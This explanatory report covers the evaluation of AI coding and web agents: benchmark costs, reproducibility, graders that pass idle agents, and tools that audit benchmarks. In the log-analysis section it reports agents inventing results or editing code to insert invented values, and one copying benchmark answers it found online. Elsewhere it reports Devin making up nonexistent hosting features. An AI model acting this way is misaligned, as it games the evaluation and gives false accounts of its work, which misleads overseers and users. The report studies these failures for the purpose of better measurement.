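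According to SWE-bench's website, its developers later set up a separate ranking, "Bash Only", to compare language models (Bash is the usual Linux command line). Using the same scaffold for every model makes the models easier to compare, though a model that needs a better interface to do well will look worse than it is. The scaffold still matters for much stronger models. *Harness-of-Harness* (2026) added a layer of software around OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which raised its score on a game development benchmark by 21.9 points, to 71.5, after three rounds of work with the same model, GPT-5.5.

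### What outsiders could check in spring 2024

| | Upwork video | Devin's SWE-bench score | SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did outsiders know the exact task? | Only after finding the job post | Yes | Yes |
| Did they know how many tasks failed? | No | Yes, 491 of 570 | Yes, 2,008 of 2,294 |
| Could they grade the results again? | Partly, by pausing the video | Yes | Yes |
| Did they know the model? | No | No | Yes |
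| Could they run the agent themselves? | No | No | Yes |

Brown could criticise the video only because the job post and the repository were public and the screen was legible. Even after a lot of investigation, he couldn't find out how many other Upwork jobs Devin had tried. Cognition's score was much easier to check. The company published its harness and all of Devin's patches, including the failures, so OpenDevin could regrade them within weeks. But regrading the patches couldn't show whether Devin would do as well on a second run. Readers also had to trust Cognition's own inspection for evidence that Devin had found its fixes without help from the web.

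With SWE-agent, anyone could repeat the whole experiment, change part of it or look for errors in the code. The main obstacle was the cost, which averaged $2.46 per task by AutoCodeRover's figures, or roughly $5,600 for the full benchmark.

### A month with Devin

Devin went on general sale in December 2024 for about $500 a month. Husain, Flath and Whitaker (2025), in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, describe what happened when their research lab, Answer.AI, used it for its own work. It began well. Devin wrote a script to copy data from the note-taking service Notion into a Google spreadsheet, and it built a tracker for the positions of Jupiter and Saturn while the user gave instructions from a phone. If the team had stopped there, they would have had a perfect record and two good demonstrations. They went on to 20 tasks:

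| Kind of task | Success | Failure | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create a new project | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Do research | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Analyse existing code | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Change existing code | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 3 | 14 | 3 |

One team member spent several hours trying to get Devin to build a feature, then gave up and wrote it in about 90 minutes. Other failures were hard to spot. Devin produced a colour theme for a website that looked fine, but when the user tried to modify it, they found that it did nothing and the colours on the screen were the defaults. In one inconclusive case, the user had unknowingly asked for something that the hosting service Railway doesn't support, and Devin tried for more than a day and made up Railway features that don't exist. The team could find no pattern that predicted which tasks would work, and preferred Cursor, a code editor in which the programmer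 directs the model step by step.

Twenty tasks are too few for a precise estimate. The standard-error formula puts the lower end of the interval below zero, so an exact calculation is needed, and it gives a success rate of anywhere from 3% to 38%. The observed 15% is close to Devin's SWE-bench score by coincidence, as the tasks were different and Devin was nine months older. Devin failed all five tasks on existing code, the work most like SWE-bench. This contradicts the impression that the launch videos gave but is consistent with the benchmark score, because an agent that succeeds 13.86% of the time would fail five times in a row about 47% of the time (0.8614^5).

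The sample was also specific to Answer.AI. Three of those five tasks involved nbdev, a tool for writing software in notebooks that the lab relies on and many programmers never use. The team judged the results themselves and did not give another agent the same 20 tasks. But they published every task with the reason for its verdict, which Cognition had not done for its Upwork jobs.

An engineer at Liquid AI got similar results in *Testing Devin* (2024). Devin fully completed one of ten tasks, the simplest, and partly completed another, at a total cost of $212. Four months later, the same engineer was much happier with Devin. In *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (2025), he compared using it to having three to five interns and called the $500 a month a good investment, though he complained that AI coding tools still failed as soon as a task became slightly more complex. Devin had probably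 improved by then. Cognition's *Devin annual performance review 2025* (2025) reports that the rate at which Devin's pull requests were merged doubled over the year. But an agent that often fails can also be worth paying for if its user learns which tasks to give it and abandons bad attempts early, both of which the Answer.AI team had found difficult.

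## Princeton's re-runs of published agents: cost, shortcuts and reproducibility

In spring 2024, the OpenDevin project could regrade Devin's patches but couldn't run Devin itself. Many academic agents were published with their code, so outsiders could rerun them and measure their cost. A Princeton group separate from the developers of SWE-bench did this for three agents with high reported scores on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems.

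### Three agents against simple retrying

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, chose agents with top reported scores and public code. (AgentCoder, which led the ranking they consulted, dropped out because they could find no code for it.) Most HumanEval problems come with a few example tests, separate from the tests that decide the score. All three agents run their code on example tests and do something about a failure:

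- Reflexion has the model write down why its code was wrong and then try again.
- LDB follows the program step by step as it runs, to find the faulty part.
- LATS explores several alternative solutions, much as a chess program looks at several lines of play.

Kapoor and colleagues compared these agents with the models on their own and with three much simpler strategies. "Retry" asks the model again, up to five attempts in all, until its code passes the example tests. "Warming" does the same but raises the model's temperature, the setting for deliberate randomness, from 0 to 0.5 along the way. "Escalation" starts with a small, cheap model and hands each problem that fails the example tests to a more expensive one, ending with GPT-4. They ran everything five times, with these average results at April 2024 prices:

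| System | Problems solved | Cost of all 164 problems |
|---|---|---|
| LATS with GPT-4 | 88.0% | $134.50 |
| LATS with GPT-3.5 | 80.4% | $9.49 |
| LDB with GPT-4 | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| LDB with GPT-3.5 | 80.2% | $0.63 |
| Reflexion with GPT-4 | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| Retry with GPT-4 | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| Warming with GPT-4 | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 |
| GPT-4 alone | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| GPT-3.5 alone | 73.9% | $0.05 |

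LATS cost 55 times as much as warming and solved fewer problems. Reflexion did no better than GPT-4 alone. LDB matched warming, scoring only 0.1 points higher, the equivalent of a sixth of a problem, but cost 2.6 times as much. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no earlier paper that had compared a new agent with any of their three simple strategies on this test, so nobody had checked whether the more elaborate parts of these agents improved on asking the model again.

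The newer GPT-4 might have seen HumanEval's answers in training, so the Princeton researchers repeated the experiment with the June 2023 model versions. The pattern was the same. Warming scored 90.6% for $3.88, LDB 91.2% for $9.31, and LATS 83.5% for $360.02. With GPT-3.5, LATS was still running on one problem after five hours, and they counted that problem as a failure.

These results are weaker evidence about agents on harder tasks. GPT-4 alone left only about 17 of the 164 problems unsolved, so a better agent design had little room to improve the score. On SWE-bench Lite, SWE-agent's interface did outperform an ordinary command line with the same model. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in the journal version of *AI Agents That Matter*, also note that OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, outperformed the older GPT-4o even when GPT-4o got retries, reflection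 and comparable computing power. In 2024 they had written of a "lack of evidence" that planning and reflection caused the gains, which the journal version changed to a lack of clarity.

### Why accuracy alone rewards repeated attempts

A programming agent can write several solutions, run them on example tests, and submit only code that passes, which officially counts as one attempt. Someone who films an agent 20 times can likewise pick out the one run that succeeded.

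Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem 30% of the time, and the example tests catch every mistake. With up to five attempts, its chance of success is

1 − 0.7^5 = 83%

and it makes 0.83/0.3, or about 2.8, attempts on average. The score and the bill have both gone up 2.8-fold, but the model is no better than before, and nobody has learned anything about how to design an agent. The score can keep rising for a very long time. Kapoor and colleagues cite AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, which went from almost no problems solved to over 15% with 1,000 attempts per problem, and to over 30% with a million.

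Real example tests miss some mistakes, and this sets a limit. If one wrong solution in ten gets past them, even an agent with unlimited attempts will end up with a correct answer only

0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 81%

of the time. (The group has since written a paper on such limits, *Inference Scaling fLaws*, according to Princeton University's *SAgE*, its website.) Escalation suffered from the same problem. Some wrong solutions from the cheap models passed the example tests, so GPT-4 never saw those problems, and escalation ended up below GPT-4 alone.

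### The accuracy–cost frontier

Kapoor and colleagues therefore recommend plotting every agent by cost and accuracy. An agent is on the frontier if no alternative is both cheaper and more accurate. Reflexion is not on it, because warming costs $1.45 less and solves more problems.

GPT-4 alone is a less obvious case. Escalation is cheaper but less accurate, and warming is more accurate but costs more. But a user can mix the two. If they send a random three-quarters of the problems to warming and the rest to escalation, they pay

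0.75 × $2.45 + 0.25 × $0.27 = $1.91

and can expect to solve 0.75 × 93.2% + 0.25 × 85.0%, or about 91%. That is slightly cheaper than GPT-4 alone and more accurate, so GPT-4 alone is not on the frontier either.

The frontier also shows what extra accuracy costs. Warming solves about 13 more problems than escalation for an extra $2.18, or 16 cents each. Moving from warming to LDB would cost about $24 per extra problem, if the 0.1-point difference between them were real. Whether either move is worthwhile depends on how much the user values a solved problem.

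Developers can also consider both accuracy and cost when they design an agent. Kapoor and colleagues tested this on HotPotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. DSPy, a tool for building agents, improves results by adding worked examples to every request, but the user pays for those examples each time. Kapoor and colleagues used software to search for a set of examples that was both effective and short. With GPT-3.5, the resulting agent found all the necessary articles for 50.9% of questions and cost 17 cents per 100 questions, compared with 47.0% and 38 cents for one of DSPy's standard methods. The search cost about $2.70, which the savings would cover after roughly 1,300 questions.

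### Changing prices and capability ceilings

Dollar figures go out of date quickly. In April 2024 LATS cost $360 with the older GPT-4 and $134.50 with the newer one, mainly because OpenAI charged two to three times as much per token for the older model. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge this and ask evaluators to publish token counts as well, so that anyone can recalculate the cost at current prices. Comparisons between agents that use the same model remain fairly reliable when prices change, since a price cut affects them all, but comparisons across different models can become misleading.

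They also distinguish two purposes of testing. A researcher testing whether a new training method works has good reason to ignore prices, which depend on things like the size of the company. A business choosing a product wants to know what it would pay this month.

Even correct prices can mislead a business if the test doesn't resemble how it will use the model. NovelQA, a benchmark of questions about whole novels, gives the model a book and asks all the questions about it at once. GPT-4 cost $99.80 to run this way on 88 novels. An agent that searched each novel for ten relevant passages and showed GPT-4 only those cost $52.80, with practically the same accuracy (about 68%). But readers usually ask one question at a time, and the model must then process the whole novel again for each. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that a single question about a new novel would cost $1.12 with the full text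 and 5 cents with the search, a 22-fold difference compared with less than twofold on the benchmark.

A cost of $134.50 hardly matters to someone who wants to know whether any agent can break into a bank's computers or prove an open conjecture, because they care about the highest score anyone can reach. Kapoor and colleagues reply that evaluators should control for cost even in these cases, because otherwise they can't tell a better design from a larger number of attempts. They add that the cost of a dangerous ability helps show how soon it might spread. These are good reasons to report what a score cost, but not to limit spending. An evaluator who stops each attempt at $4, as SWE-agent's developers did, can't find out what the agent would do with $400.

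### WebArena and an agent fitted to it

WebArena tests agents on copies of six websites: the code host GitLab, the forum Reddit, Wikipedia, OpenStreetMap, an online shop and a system for managing a shop's content. It also gives them a calculator and a notepad. The 812 tasks include finding the addresses of all US international airports within a 60 km drive of Niagara Falls, and posting a question in a forum about New York.

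In mid-2024 an agent named STeP led the WebArena ranking with 35.8%, more than double the score of the best agent in the WebArena paper and over ten points ahead of the next agent. Kapoor and colleagues found that its developers had written fixed routines for the kinds of task in the benchmark. For example, several tasks require a visit to a Reddit user's profile, and STeP's routine for this adds "/user/" and the person's name to the web address. That always works on WebArena's copy of Reddit, which never changes, but it would stop working if the real site reorganised its addresses. An agent may need dozens of such routines for one task, so even a small chance of failure in each adds up.

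STeP's developers did nothing dishonest. They wanted to show how to combine routines for tasks known in advance, which might be useful to a company automating its own website. But the 35.8% is not a good estimate of how often STeP would succeed on an unfamiliar website. Kapoor and colleagues expect its accuracy to be drastically lower there, because none of the routines would apply. They did not test this, but they are almost certainly right about the routines.

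### Four levels of generality

A held-out set would have exposed the problem, if it contained the right things. More Reddit tasks of the same kind would not have been enough. Kapoor and colleagues argue that the more general an agent claims to be, the more the held-out tasks must differ from the ones its developers can see. They distinguish four levels, and counted how many benchmarks had a suitable held-out set or at least planned one:

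| What the benchmark is meant to measure | What to hold out | Suitable, 2024 | Suitable, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task under fixed conditions, such as US school maths problems | More examples of the same kind | 1 of 1 | 1 of 2 |
| One task under changing conditions, such as booking flights on a site that gets redesigned | Examples that differ from the visible ones | 3 of 6 | 4 of 10 |
| Any task in one domain, such as the web | Entirely new tasks | 1 of 8 | 3 of 18 |
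| Tasks in any domain | Entirely new domains | 0 of 2 | 0 of 3 |

Overall, 5 of 17 benchmarks passed in 2024 and 8 of 33 in the journal version. Seventeen of the 33 had no held-out set and no announced plan for one.

In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues found that neither SWE-bench nor GAIA held out the right kind of test data for its level of generality. They put SWE-bench at the second level and suggested holding out repositories in languages other than Python. They put GAIA at the top level, where withholding about 300 questions is not enough because it is unclear whether these differ in kind from the public ones. An agent could be tuned to GAIA's style of question without seeing any of the withheld answers.

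The standard is very demanding at its top level, where a benchmark must keep whole domains secret. Agent developers then can't learn much about what it measures, and Kapoor and colleagues themselves wonder whether several single-domain benchmarks would work better. They also had to guess the level of many benchmarks because the papers often don't make it clear. Still, they have a good argument for making benchmark developers responsible for preventing shortcuts. Closing a loophole once takes far less work than checking every agent for signs of having used it.

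### Scores that did not come out the same

On HumanEval, the re-runs often gave different results from the published papers:

| System | Published | Average of five re-runs | Range of re-runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LATS with GPT-4 | 94.4% | 88.0% | 82.3–91.5% |
| LATS with GPT-3.5 | 83.8% | 80.4% | 78.7–83.5% |
| Reflexion with GPT-4 | 91.0% | 87.8% | 86.0–90.9% |
| LDB with GPT-3.5, starting from Reflexion's code | 95.1% | 88.9% | 86.6–91.5% |
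| LDB with GPT-3.5 | 82.9% | 80.2% | 78.7–82.9% |
| LDB with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 | 89.6% | 91.0% | 89.0–92.1% |
| GPT-4 alone, as given in the LDB paper | 75.0% | 89.6% | 87.8–90.9% |

Four of the six published agent scores are higher than the best of five re-runs. The re-runs used a newer GPT-4 than the original papers, so they are not exact repetitions. But the newer model can't be the reason LATS and Reflexion scored lower, because both did even worse with the older one.

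The figure for GPT-4 alone matters most for what readers concluded. LDB with both models beat GPT-4 by 14.6 points in the published numbers and by 1.4 in the re-runs.

Kapoor and colleagues traced several of the differences to specific causes:

- HumanEval has no example tests for three of its problems, because its developers wrote it for models that answer once. LATS and Reflexion need example tests, so their developers left these problems out, while LDB's developers wrote new tests. LATS's developers also dropped a fourth problem that caused an error. This can change a score by at most two or three points.
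- The LATS evaluation ran some solutions on only part of the tests, which let wrong code pass. This accounted for about 3 points.
- The LDB paper credited GPT-3.5 with the starting code for its 95.1% result. The code actually came from GPT-4.

WebArena's copy of Reddit limits how often a user can post, as the real site does, so an agent that attempts several posting tasks in a row gets blocked. The limit affected 2 of the 129 Reddit tasks for WebArena's own agent and 30 for STeP. The same agent could therefore score differently if the tasks ran in another order, although the usual scoring method depends on order making no difference. WebArena's automatic login to Reddit was also unfinished, and the agent failed without reporting an error. STeP's developers left out eight tasks for unclear reasons, and their records listed some failed tasks as successes. Some of these errors lower STeP's score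 and others raise it, and Kapoor and colleagues don't give a corrected figure.

The Princeton researchers blame most of this on missing standards rather than on careless developers. A benchmark's scoring software is often designed for one kind of agent, so people who build another kind write their own and introduce new mistakes. High costs make those mistakes hard to notice. A single pass of SWE-agent over the full SWE-bench could cost more than $8,000, so few developers repeat their runs or publish error bars.

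In *New paper*, a post on its blog AI As Normal Technology, the group was cautiously optimistic because researchers increasingly share their code, which makes errors easier to find, and because products that rely on misleading tests soon fail. It also noted that plots of accuracy against cost had become more common in the two months since it first blogged about them. But the group had re-run only a handful of agents, and each had needed its own set-up.

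### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

The same group, with many collaborators, then built a common harness. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, report 21,730 runs, each an attempt by one agent at one task, with 9 models on 9 benchmarks. The total cost was about $40,000. The harness accepts any agent that can take a task and return an answer. It records every request to the model, adds up the cost, and can spread the work over hundreds of rented computers, so that a test that used to take weeks takes hours. The benchmarks differ greatly in price:

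| Benchmark | Kind of task | Average cost per agent |
|---|---|---|
| ScienceAgentBench | Analysing and plotting scientific data | $13 |
| TAU-bench Airline | Airline customer service | $49 |
| USACO | Programming contests | $79 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproducing published research | $109 |
| AssistantBench | Web searches in many steps | $120 |
| SciCode | Writing scientific algorithms | $203 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 software repairs | $326 |
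| GAIA | Research questions | $368 |
| Online Mind2Web | Operating live websites | $452 |

Claude Opus 4.1, the most expensive model, was on the accuracy–cost frontier for only one of the nine benchmarks, while Gemini 2.0 Flash was on it for seven and GPT-5 for four. These counts don't rank the models by ability, because a very cheap model can be on the frontier while failing most of the tasks, and Gemini 2.0 Flash cost less than a hundredth as much per token as Opus. Measured by tokens instead of dollars, Opus was on the frontier for three benchmarks, so Anthropic's prices partly explain its poor result. Prices also changed during the project, and OpenAI's o3 had become 80% cheaper since its release.

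Scaffolds also made a large difference to cost. On Online Mind2Web, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 37% for $246 with the SeeAct scaffold and 40% for $1,577 with Browser-Use. The cost gap was wider in a pair of SciCode results on *HAL*, Princeton University's leaderboard website, where OpenAI's o3 with tools scored 9.2% for $111.11 and its smaller o4-mini without tools scored the same for $1.74. Scaffolds written for one benchmark usually beat a general one that Kapoor and colleagues had built, in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench and 11 of 12 on the software repairs. On GAIA, however, the general scaffold now holds the top three places on the website.

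The most widely quoted result concerns reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model thinks before it acts. Kapoor and colleagues write in their abstract that more effort reduced accuracy in most runs, but their count includes ties. Accuracy was equal or lower with more effort in 21 of 36 comparisons, and higher in the other 15. A fair coin would land heads at least 21 times in 36 tosses about 20% of the time. Most agents also ran only once, and on a benchmark of 50 tasks the standard error of a score near 50% is about 7 points. The evidence therefore supports only the weaker claim that more effort did not reliably help these agents. "High" effort for the Claude models meant a budget of only 4,096 tokens, so the result may not apply to models that think for much longer.

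Kapoor and colleagues didn't run Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because they estimated it would cost about $20,000, so the project has no result for the most expensive model on the most expensive benchmark.

### What the logs contained

Kapoor and colleagues also examined how agents got their scores. There were thousands of long logs, too many to read by hand, so they used Docent, a tool in which a language model searches logs for behaviour the user describes, such as guessing an answer. They checked samples of what it flagged on three benchmarks and agreed with it in 87% to 100% of cases, but they didn't measure how much it missed.

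On CORE-Bench, agents are supposed to run a paper's code and report the results. One agent with o4-mini guessed the results from general knowledge instead of running the code. Another, with DeepSeek V3, edited the program to contain invented values. On AssistantBench, agents came across the benchmark's own answers online in eight cases. In one of these, which project member Kirgis (2025) shows in the talk *The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL)*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's web search returned the dataset with the answer. In two of the three cases that the paper describes, the agent carried on without using the answer, so not every case was cheating. But the paper also describes an agent that opened the dataset's page and copied the answer.

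Some failures were much worse than others. In the airline tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 paid with the wrong credit card and couldn't reverse the payment, and in another run it charged $2,010 to a customer with a budget of $1,000. Both runs scored zero, the same score they would have received if the agent had given up.

Kapoor and colleagues had to throw away the scores from one scaffold, which was part of the official TAU-bench software and showed the model worked examples before each task. When they searched the logs, they found that the examples included tasks from the test itself. By then they had spent about $1,000 on these runs and had seen nothing suspicious in the scores.

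The logs also contained failures that were not the agents' fault. In 40% to 56% of failed tasks, depending on the benchmark, the agent encountered an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing library. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes followed AssistantBench's instruction not to guess so strictly that it withheld answers it had found.

Kapoor and colleagues found that agents that checked their own work, for example by writing a test or consulting a second source, had 1.87 times the odds of success of those that didn't, after controlling for the task, the model and several other behaviours. This would raise a 50% chance of success to 65%. Some of the difference may arise because an agent that is already close to a solution is more likely to have something to check.

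### What a common harness could not fix

Companies can change a model without changing its name. Together AI, which sells access to open models, replaced DeepSeek R1 with a newer version under the same label, so tests from before and after the switch measured different models. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to various providers, could send two requests for the same model to copies compressed by different amounts. OpenAI broke many scaffolds by removing a setting they relied on from its new models. If an agent exceeds a provider's request limit and doesn't report it, the harness records a wrong answer.

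The leaderboard's website now reports 26,597 runs and lists CORE-Bench as solved, after a change of scaffold and regrading raised Claude Opus 4.5's score to 95%. Its developers have paused adding new models, so the rankings describe the agents of 2025. They now focus on reliability, with separate measures of whether an agent behaves consistently and safely and copes with small changes, which a single accuracy score does not capture.

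## Graders that pass agents which have not done the task

A grader can mark a multiple-choice exam by comparing letters, but it has to infer whether an agent did the work from a database, a written reply or a set of test results. The same evidence can have several explanations. If a customer asks an airline's agent for a refund and the database is unchanged afterwards, the agent may have checked the ticket and rightly refused, or it may have done nothing.

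### An audit of ten benchmarks

In July 2025 Daniel Kang's group at the University of Illinois and its collaborators published an audit of such inferences, *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025). They began with 78 benchmarks, nearly all of which leading AI companies had used since January 2024. They surveyed 17 popular agent benchmarks and assessed ten of those in depth, including SWE-bench Verified, GAIA and WebArena.

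They ask two things of a benchmark. Task validity means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is about. Outcome validity means that the grader passes an attempt if and only if the agent completed the task. A score measures the ability only if both links in this chain hold:

has the ability ⇔ completes the task ⇔ passes

Each link can break in either direction. A shortcut lets an unskilled agent complete a task, and a blocked website stops a skilled one. A loose test passes wrong work, and an overly strict test fails right work. The typical mistakes depend on what the grader looks at:

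| Grading method | Used in | A typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the reply with a stored answer | GAIA | Rejects a right answer in another form |
| Look for the stored answer inside the reply | τ-bench, WebArena | Ignores wrong statements around it |
| Ask a language model to judge the reply | WebArena | The judge gets it wrong |
| Compare the final state with a stored one | τ-bench, OSWorld | The state is right for the wrong reason |
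| Run unit tests | SWE-bench | The tests miss a case |
| Run the code on random inputs | KernelBench | The inputs are too alike |

Zhu and colleagues turned the two criteria, together with good practice in reporting, into a checklist. It has 43 items, according to Kang's blog post about the audit, *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*. The items cover, for example, whether the software clears all traces of one task before the next begins, and whether a program exists that can solve every task, which would prove the tasks are possible. Seven of the ten benchmarks had faults in task validity and seven in outcome validity. All ten fell short in reporting, including eight whose developers did not acknowledge weaknesses in the design.

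One of the items that is easiest to satisfy requires developers to report the score of a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing. Only GAIA among the ten benchmarks got the point, for its comparison with a search engine.

### The airline agent that does nothing

τ-bench (also written TAU-bench) shows why that item is worth the trouble. Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, released it in June 2024. In each of the 50 airline tasks, the agent chats with a customer, played by a second language model, and can look up and change bookings in a database. It also receives the airline's rules, which forbid some of the things that customers ask for.

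In one task, the customer wants to cancel a flight and get the money back. A competent agent would

1. look up the booking,
2. see that the ticket is non-refundable,
3. apply the airline's rule, and
4. refuse the request.

None of these steps changes the database. At the end, the grader compares the database with the version the benchmark's developers stored as correct. In some tasks it also checks the agent's replies for certain words, but this task requires none. The two databases match, so the agent passes. An agent that ends the conversation immediately also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes too.

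Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that does nothing passes 19 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, or 38%. An agent built on GPT-4o had scored 35%. The three-point gap is too small to rank the two agents on so few tasks, but an agent that has never read the rules should score close to zero. The idle agent also behaves the same way every time, so its pass^k, the chance of succeeding in all of k attempts, stays at 38% however large k is. It scores only 6% on τ-bench's retail tasks, fewer of which call for a refusal.

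Some later agents scored higher than the idle one. Sierra's code page for *tau-bench* lists GPT-4o at 42% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 46%. In the general scaffold that Kapoor and colleagues built at Princeton, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54%, but GPT-5 scored 30% and o3 20%.

Even a score well above 38% is hard to interpret. An agent that scores 54% has passed 27 tasks. At most 19 of those needed no change to the database, so the agent passed between 8 and 27 of the 31 tasks that did need one, a success rate of anywhere from 26% to 87%. The tasks that call for a refusal belong in the benchmark, because an agent that refunds everyone would be a disaster for an airline. But scoring them separately would remove most of the ambiguity and take no extra effort.

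This case is hard to assign to either criterion. Zhu and colleagues present it as a failure of task validity, since the agent passes without knowing any rules. In their score sheet, however, they give τ-bench full marks on all ten task-validity items and deduct points under outcome validity instead.

### Wrong answers in the answer key

τ-bench received one of those ten points for correct stored answers, because its paper describes a manual check. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Amazon published that December, reported that some of the stored answers were wrong. In one retail task, the stored answer is to exchange an item for an identical one, although the shop's rules require a different option.

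In one airline task, the stored answer is to send a $150 certificate to a customer whose flight was delayed. The rules allow this only after the agent has changed or cancelled the booking, and this customer wants neither, so the agent should look up the customer's details and change nothing. Correcting the stored answer lets agents that follow the rules pass, but it also lets an agent that does nothing pass one more task.

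The Holistic Agent Leaderboard now lists known faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including answers that contradict the airline's rules, ambiguous requests, and requests for flights on dates that have already passed. It also publishes results on the other 26 tasks, where the best agent scores 83.1%. With so few tasks, the standard error of that score is about 7 points for a single run, so removing the faulty tasks makes the score more valid but less precise. The listed faults don't include tasks where the agent is right to refuse the request, so an agent that does nothing can presumably still pass some of the remaining tasks.

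### WebArena: errors in both directions

One WebArena task asks how long it takes to walk from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The stored answer is 63 minutes. An agent replied that the walk takes 45 minutes and the drive 8, which makes 53, and the language model judge marked this correct. Zhu and colleagues also found that the judge accepts an empty reply on tasks that have no valid answer. They estimate that faults in WebArena's grading raise scores by 1.4 to 5.2 percentage points, or 11 to 42 of its 812 tasks.

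WebArena also fails agents that have done the task. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) re-examined failed attempts on five benchmarks and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong, because the grader had rejected good work or the task was broken. On WebArena, 5 of 23 failures (21.7%) were really successes. The grader failed one agent that had correctly listed the five single-book recommendations among a forum's top ten posts about books.

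False failures may well outweigh the false passes. If an agent fails 40% of the tasks and 21.7% of those verdicts are wrong, its score is about 9 points too low, compared with at most 5 points added by false passes. But the 21.7% comes from only 23 verdicts, 5 of them wrong, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 42%.

Several teams have tried to repair WebArena. *Surfer 2* (2025), a paper on a computer-use agent, reports correcting faulty labels in 71 tasks and checking answers more strictly where the old grader had only searched them for a phrase. But scores are not comparable when each team repairs its own copy, a problem that a shared version, WebArena-Verified, solves. According to *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026), its tasks and answers have been audited, its data has numbered versions, and its graders always give the same verdict on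 the same attempt.

The new grader checks what the agent did on the websites as well as its final reply, which makes the grader harder to pass by luck. It was in use by October 2026, when *Web$hell* (2026), a paper on giving agents access to the web, reported results on 789 of the 812 tasks. The other 23 needed a copy of Wikipedia that could no longer be downloaded. The grader's consistency alone is not evidence of validity, as *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) points out.

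*Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) adds human review to a smaller version of WebArena. Reviewers check every failed attempt and change the verdict only if screenshots or the state of the website prove that the agent met the requirements, never on the agent's own account of its work. This standard of evidence is sensible, but the review can only raise scores, because it doesn't check whether the agents that passed had done the task.

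### KernelBench: tests that are too alike

In KernelBench, a model writes kernels, small programs that do the arithmetic on a graphics chip (GPU), and tries to make them faster than the standard version. The grader runs the model's kernel and the standard version on the same random numbers and compares the results. *KernelBench*, the introduction from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, described GPU programming as "a task with strong verification mechanisms".

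Every test of a given kernel used random numbers, but the inputs always had the same size and memory layout, so a kernel that worked only for that size and layout would still pass. The correct output of some tasks was also insensitive to the input numbers. One task applied softmax, which turns n numbers into n positive shares that add up to 1, and then averaged the shares. That average is always 1/n, so a matching output is little evidence that the kernel works.

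To estimate the effect, Zhu and colleagues had the model o3-mini look for flaws in a sample of generated kernels and write new tests to expose them. They checked the new tests by hand and ran them on all the kernels from an earlier project. The share of kernels judged correct was 31 percentage points lower than with KernelBench's own tests. The figure is based on real submissions, but they all came from one project, so kernels from other models could do better or worse.

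The developers responded with a new version. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* credits METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, with filtering out 43 unsuitable tasks. The lab repaired most of the faulty tasks it found and replaced the few it couldn't fix. It also added a wider range of random numbers, which users have to switch on.

The lab recommends comparing surprisingly fast kernels with the limits of the hardware. For example, multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion operations (2 × 4,096³), and Nvidia's H100 chip can do at most about 990 trillion per second at the precision in question. The job therefore takes at least

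137 billion / 990 trillion per second = 0.138 milliseconds

and a kernel that appears to finish sooner can't be doing all the work. This check needs no answer key. It exposes only impossible speeds, however, and a wrong kernel can be slow. In June 2026 a talk at PLDI (2026), a conference on programming languages, noted that most leading models now pass most of KernelBench, and argued that fixed tests are hopelessly inadequate for establishing that a kernel is correct.

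### Auditing benchmarks with language models

The audits above took a lot of expert labour, and in 2026 several groups handed much of it to language models.

The simplest approach is to check the tasks before any agent attempts them. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, had models cross-check each task's instructions, solution and grading code. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks, they found 12 faults that its creators confirmed, some of which made tasks unsolvable. On 50 bioinformatics tasks, their tool identified 83.3% of the faults that experts had found, for under $15 in total. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, applied a similar tool to 168 benchmarks and reported critical faults in over a quarter of the tasks. They used experts and independent bug reports to check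 the tool's accuracy.

Other faults become visible only when agents attempt the tasks. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and Sójka, 2026) describes scanners that search agents' logs for broken tools, guessable answers, ambiguous answer formats and access to the stored solution. The scanners found faults in five widely used benchmarks, including faults that a person reading a random sample of logs would probably have missed. The scanners also missed some cases, and their performance varied a lot between benchmarks.

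In October Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, described a tool that audits individual successes in programming benchmarks. For each solution that has passed the official tests, TestJack works as follows:

1. An auditing agent sets up three copies of the software: one with the model's solution, one with the benchmark's reference solution and one with neither.
2. It breaks the task's instructions into separate requirements and looks for any that the model's solution may violate.
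3. For each suspected fault, it writes a new test. The reference solution must pass the test and the model's solution must fail it.
4. A second agent reads the new test and rejects it if the instructions don't call for the behaviour it checks.

TestJack counts the solution as refuted if at least one test survives. It uses the reference solution to guard against incorrect tests and the second agent to guard against tests that require details specific to the reference solution.

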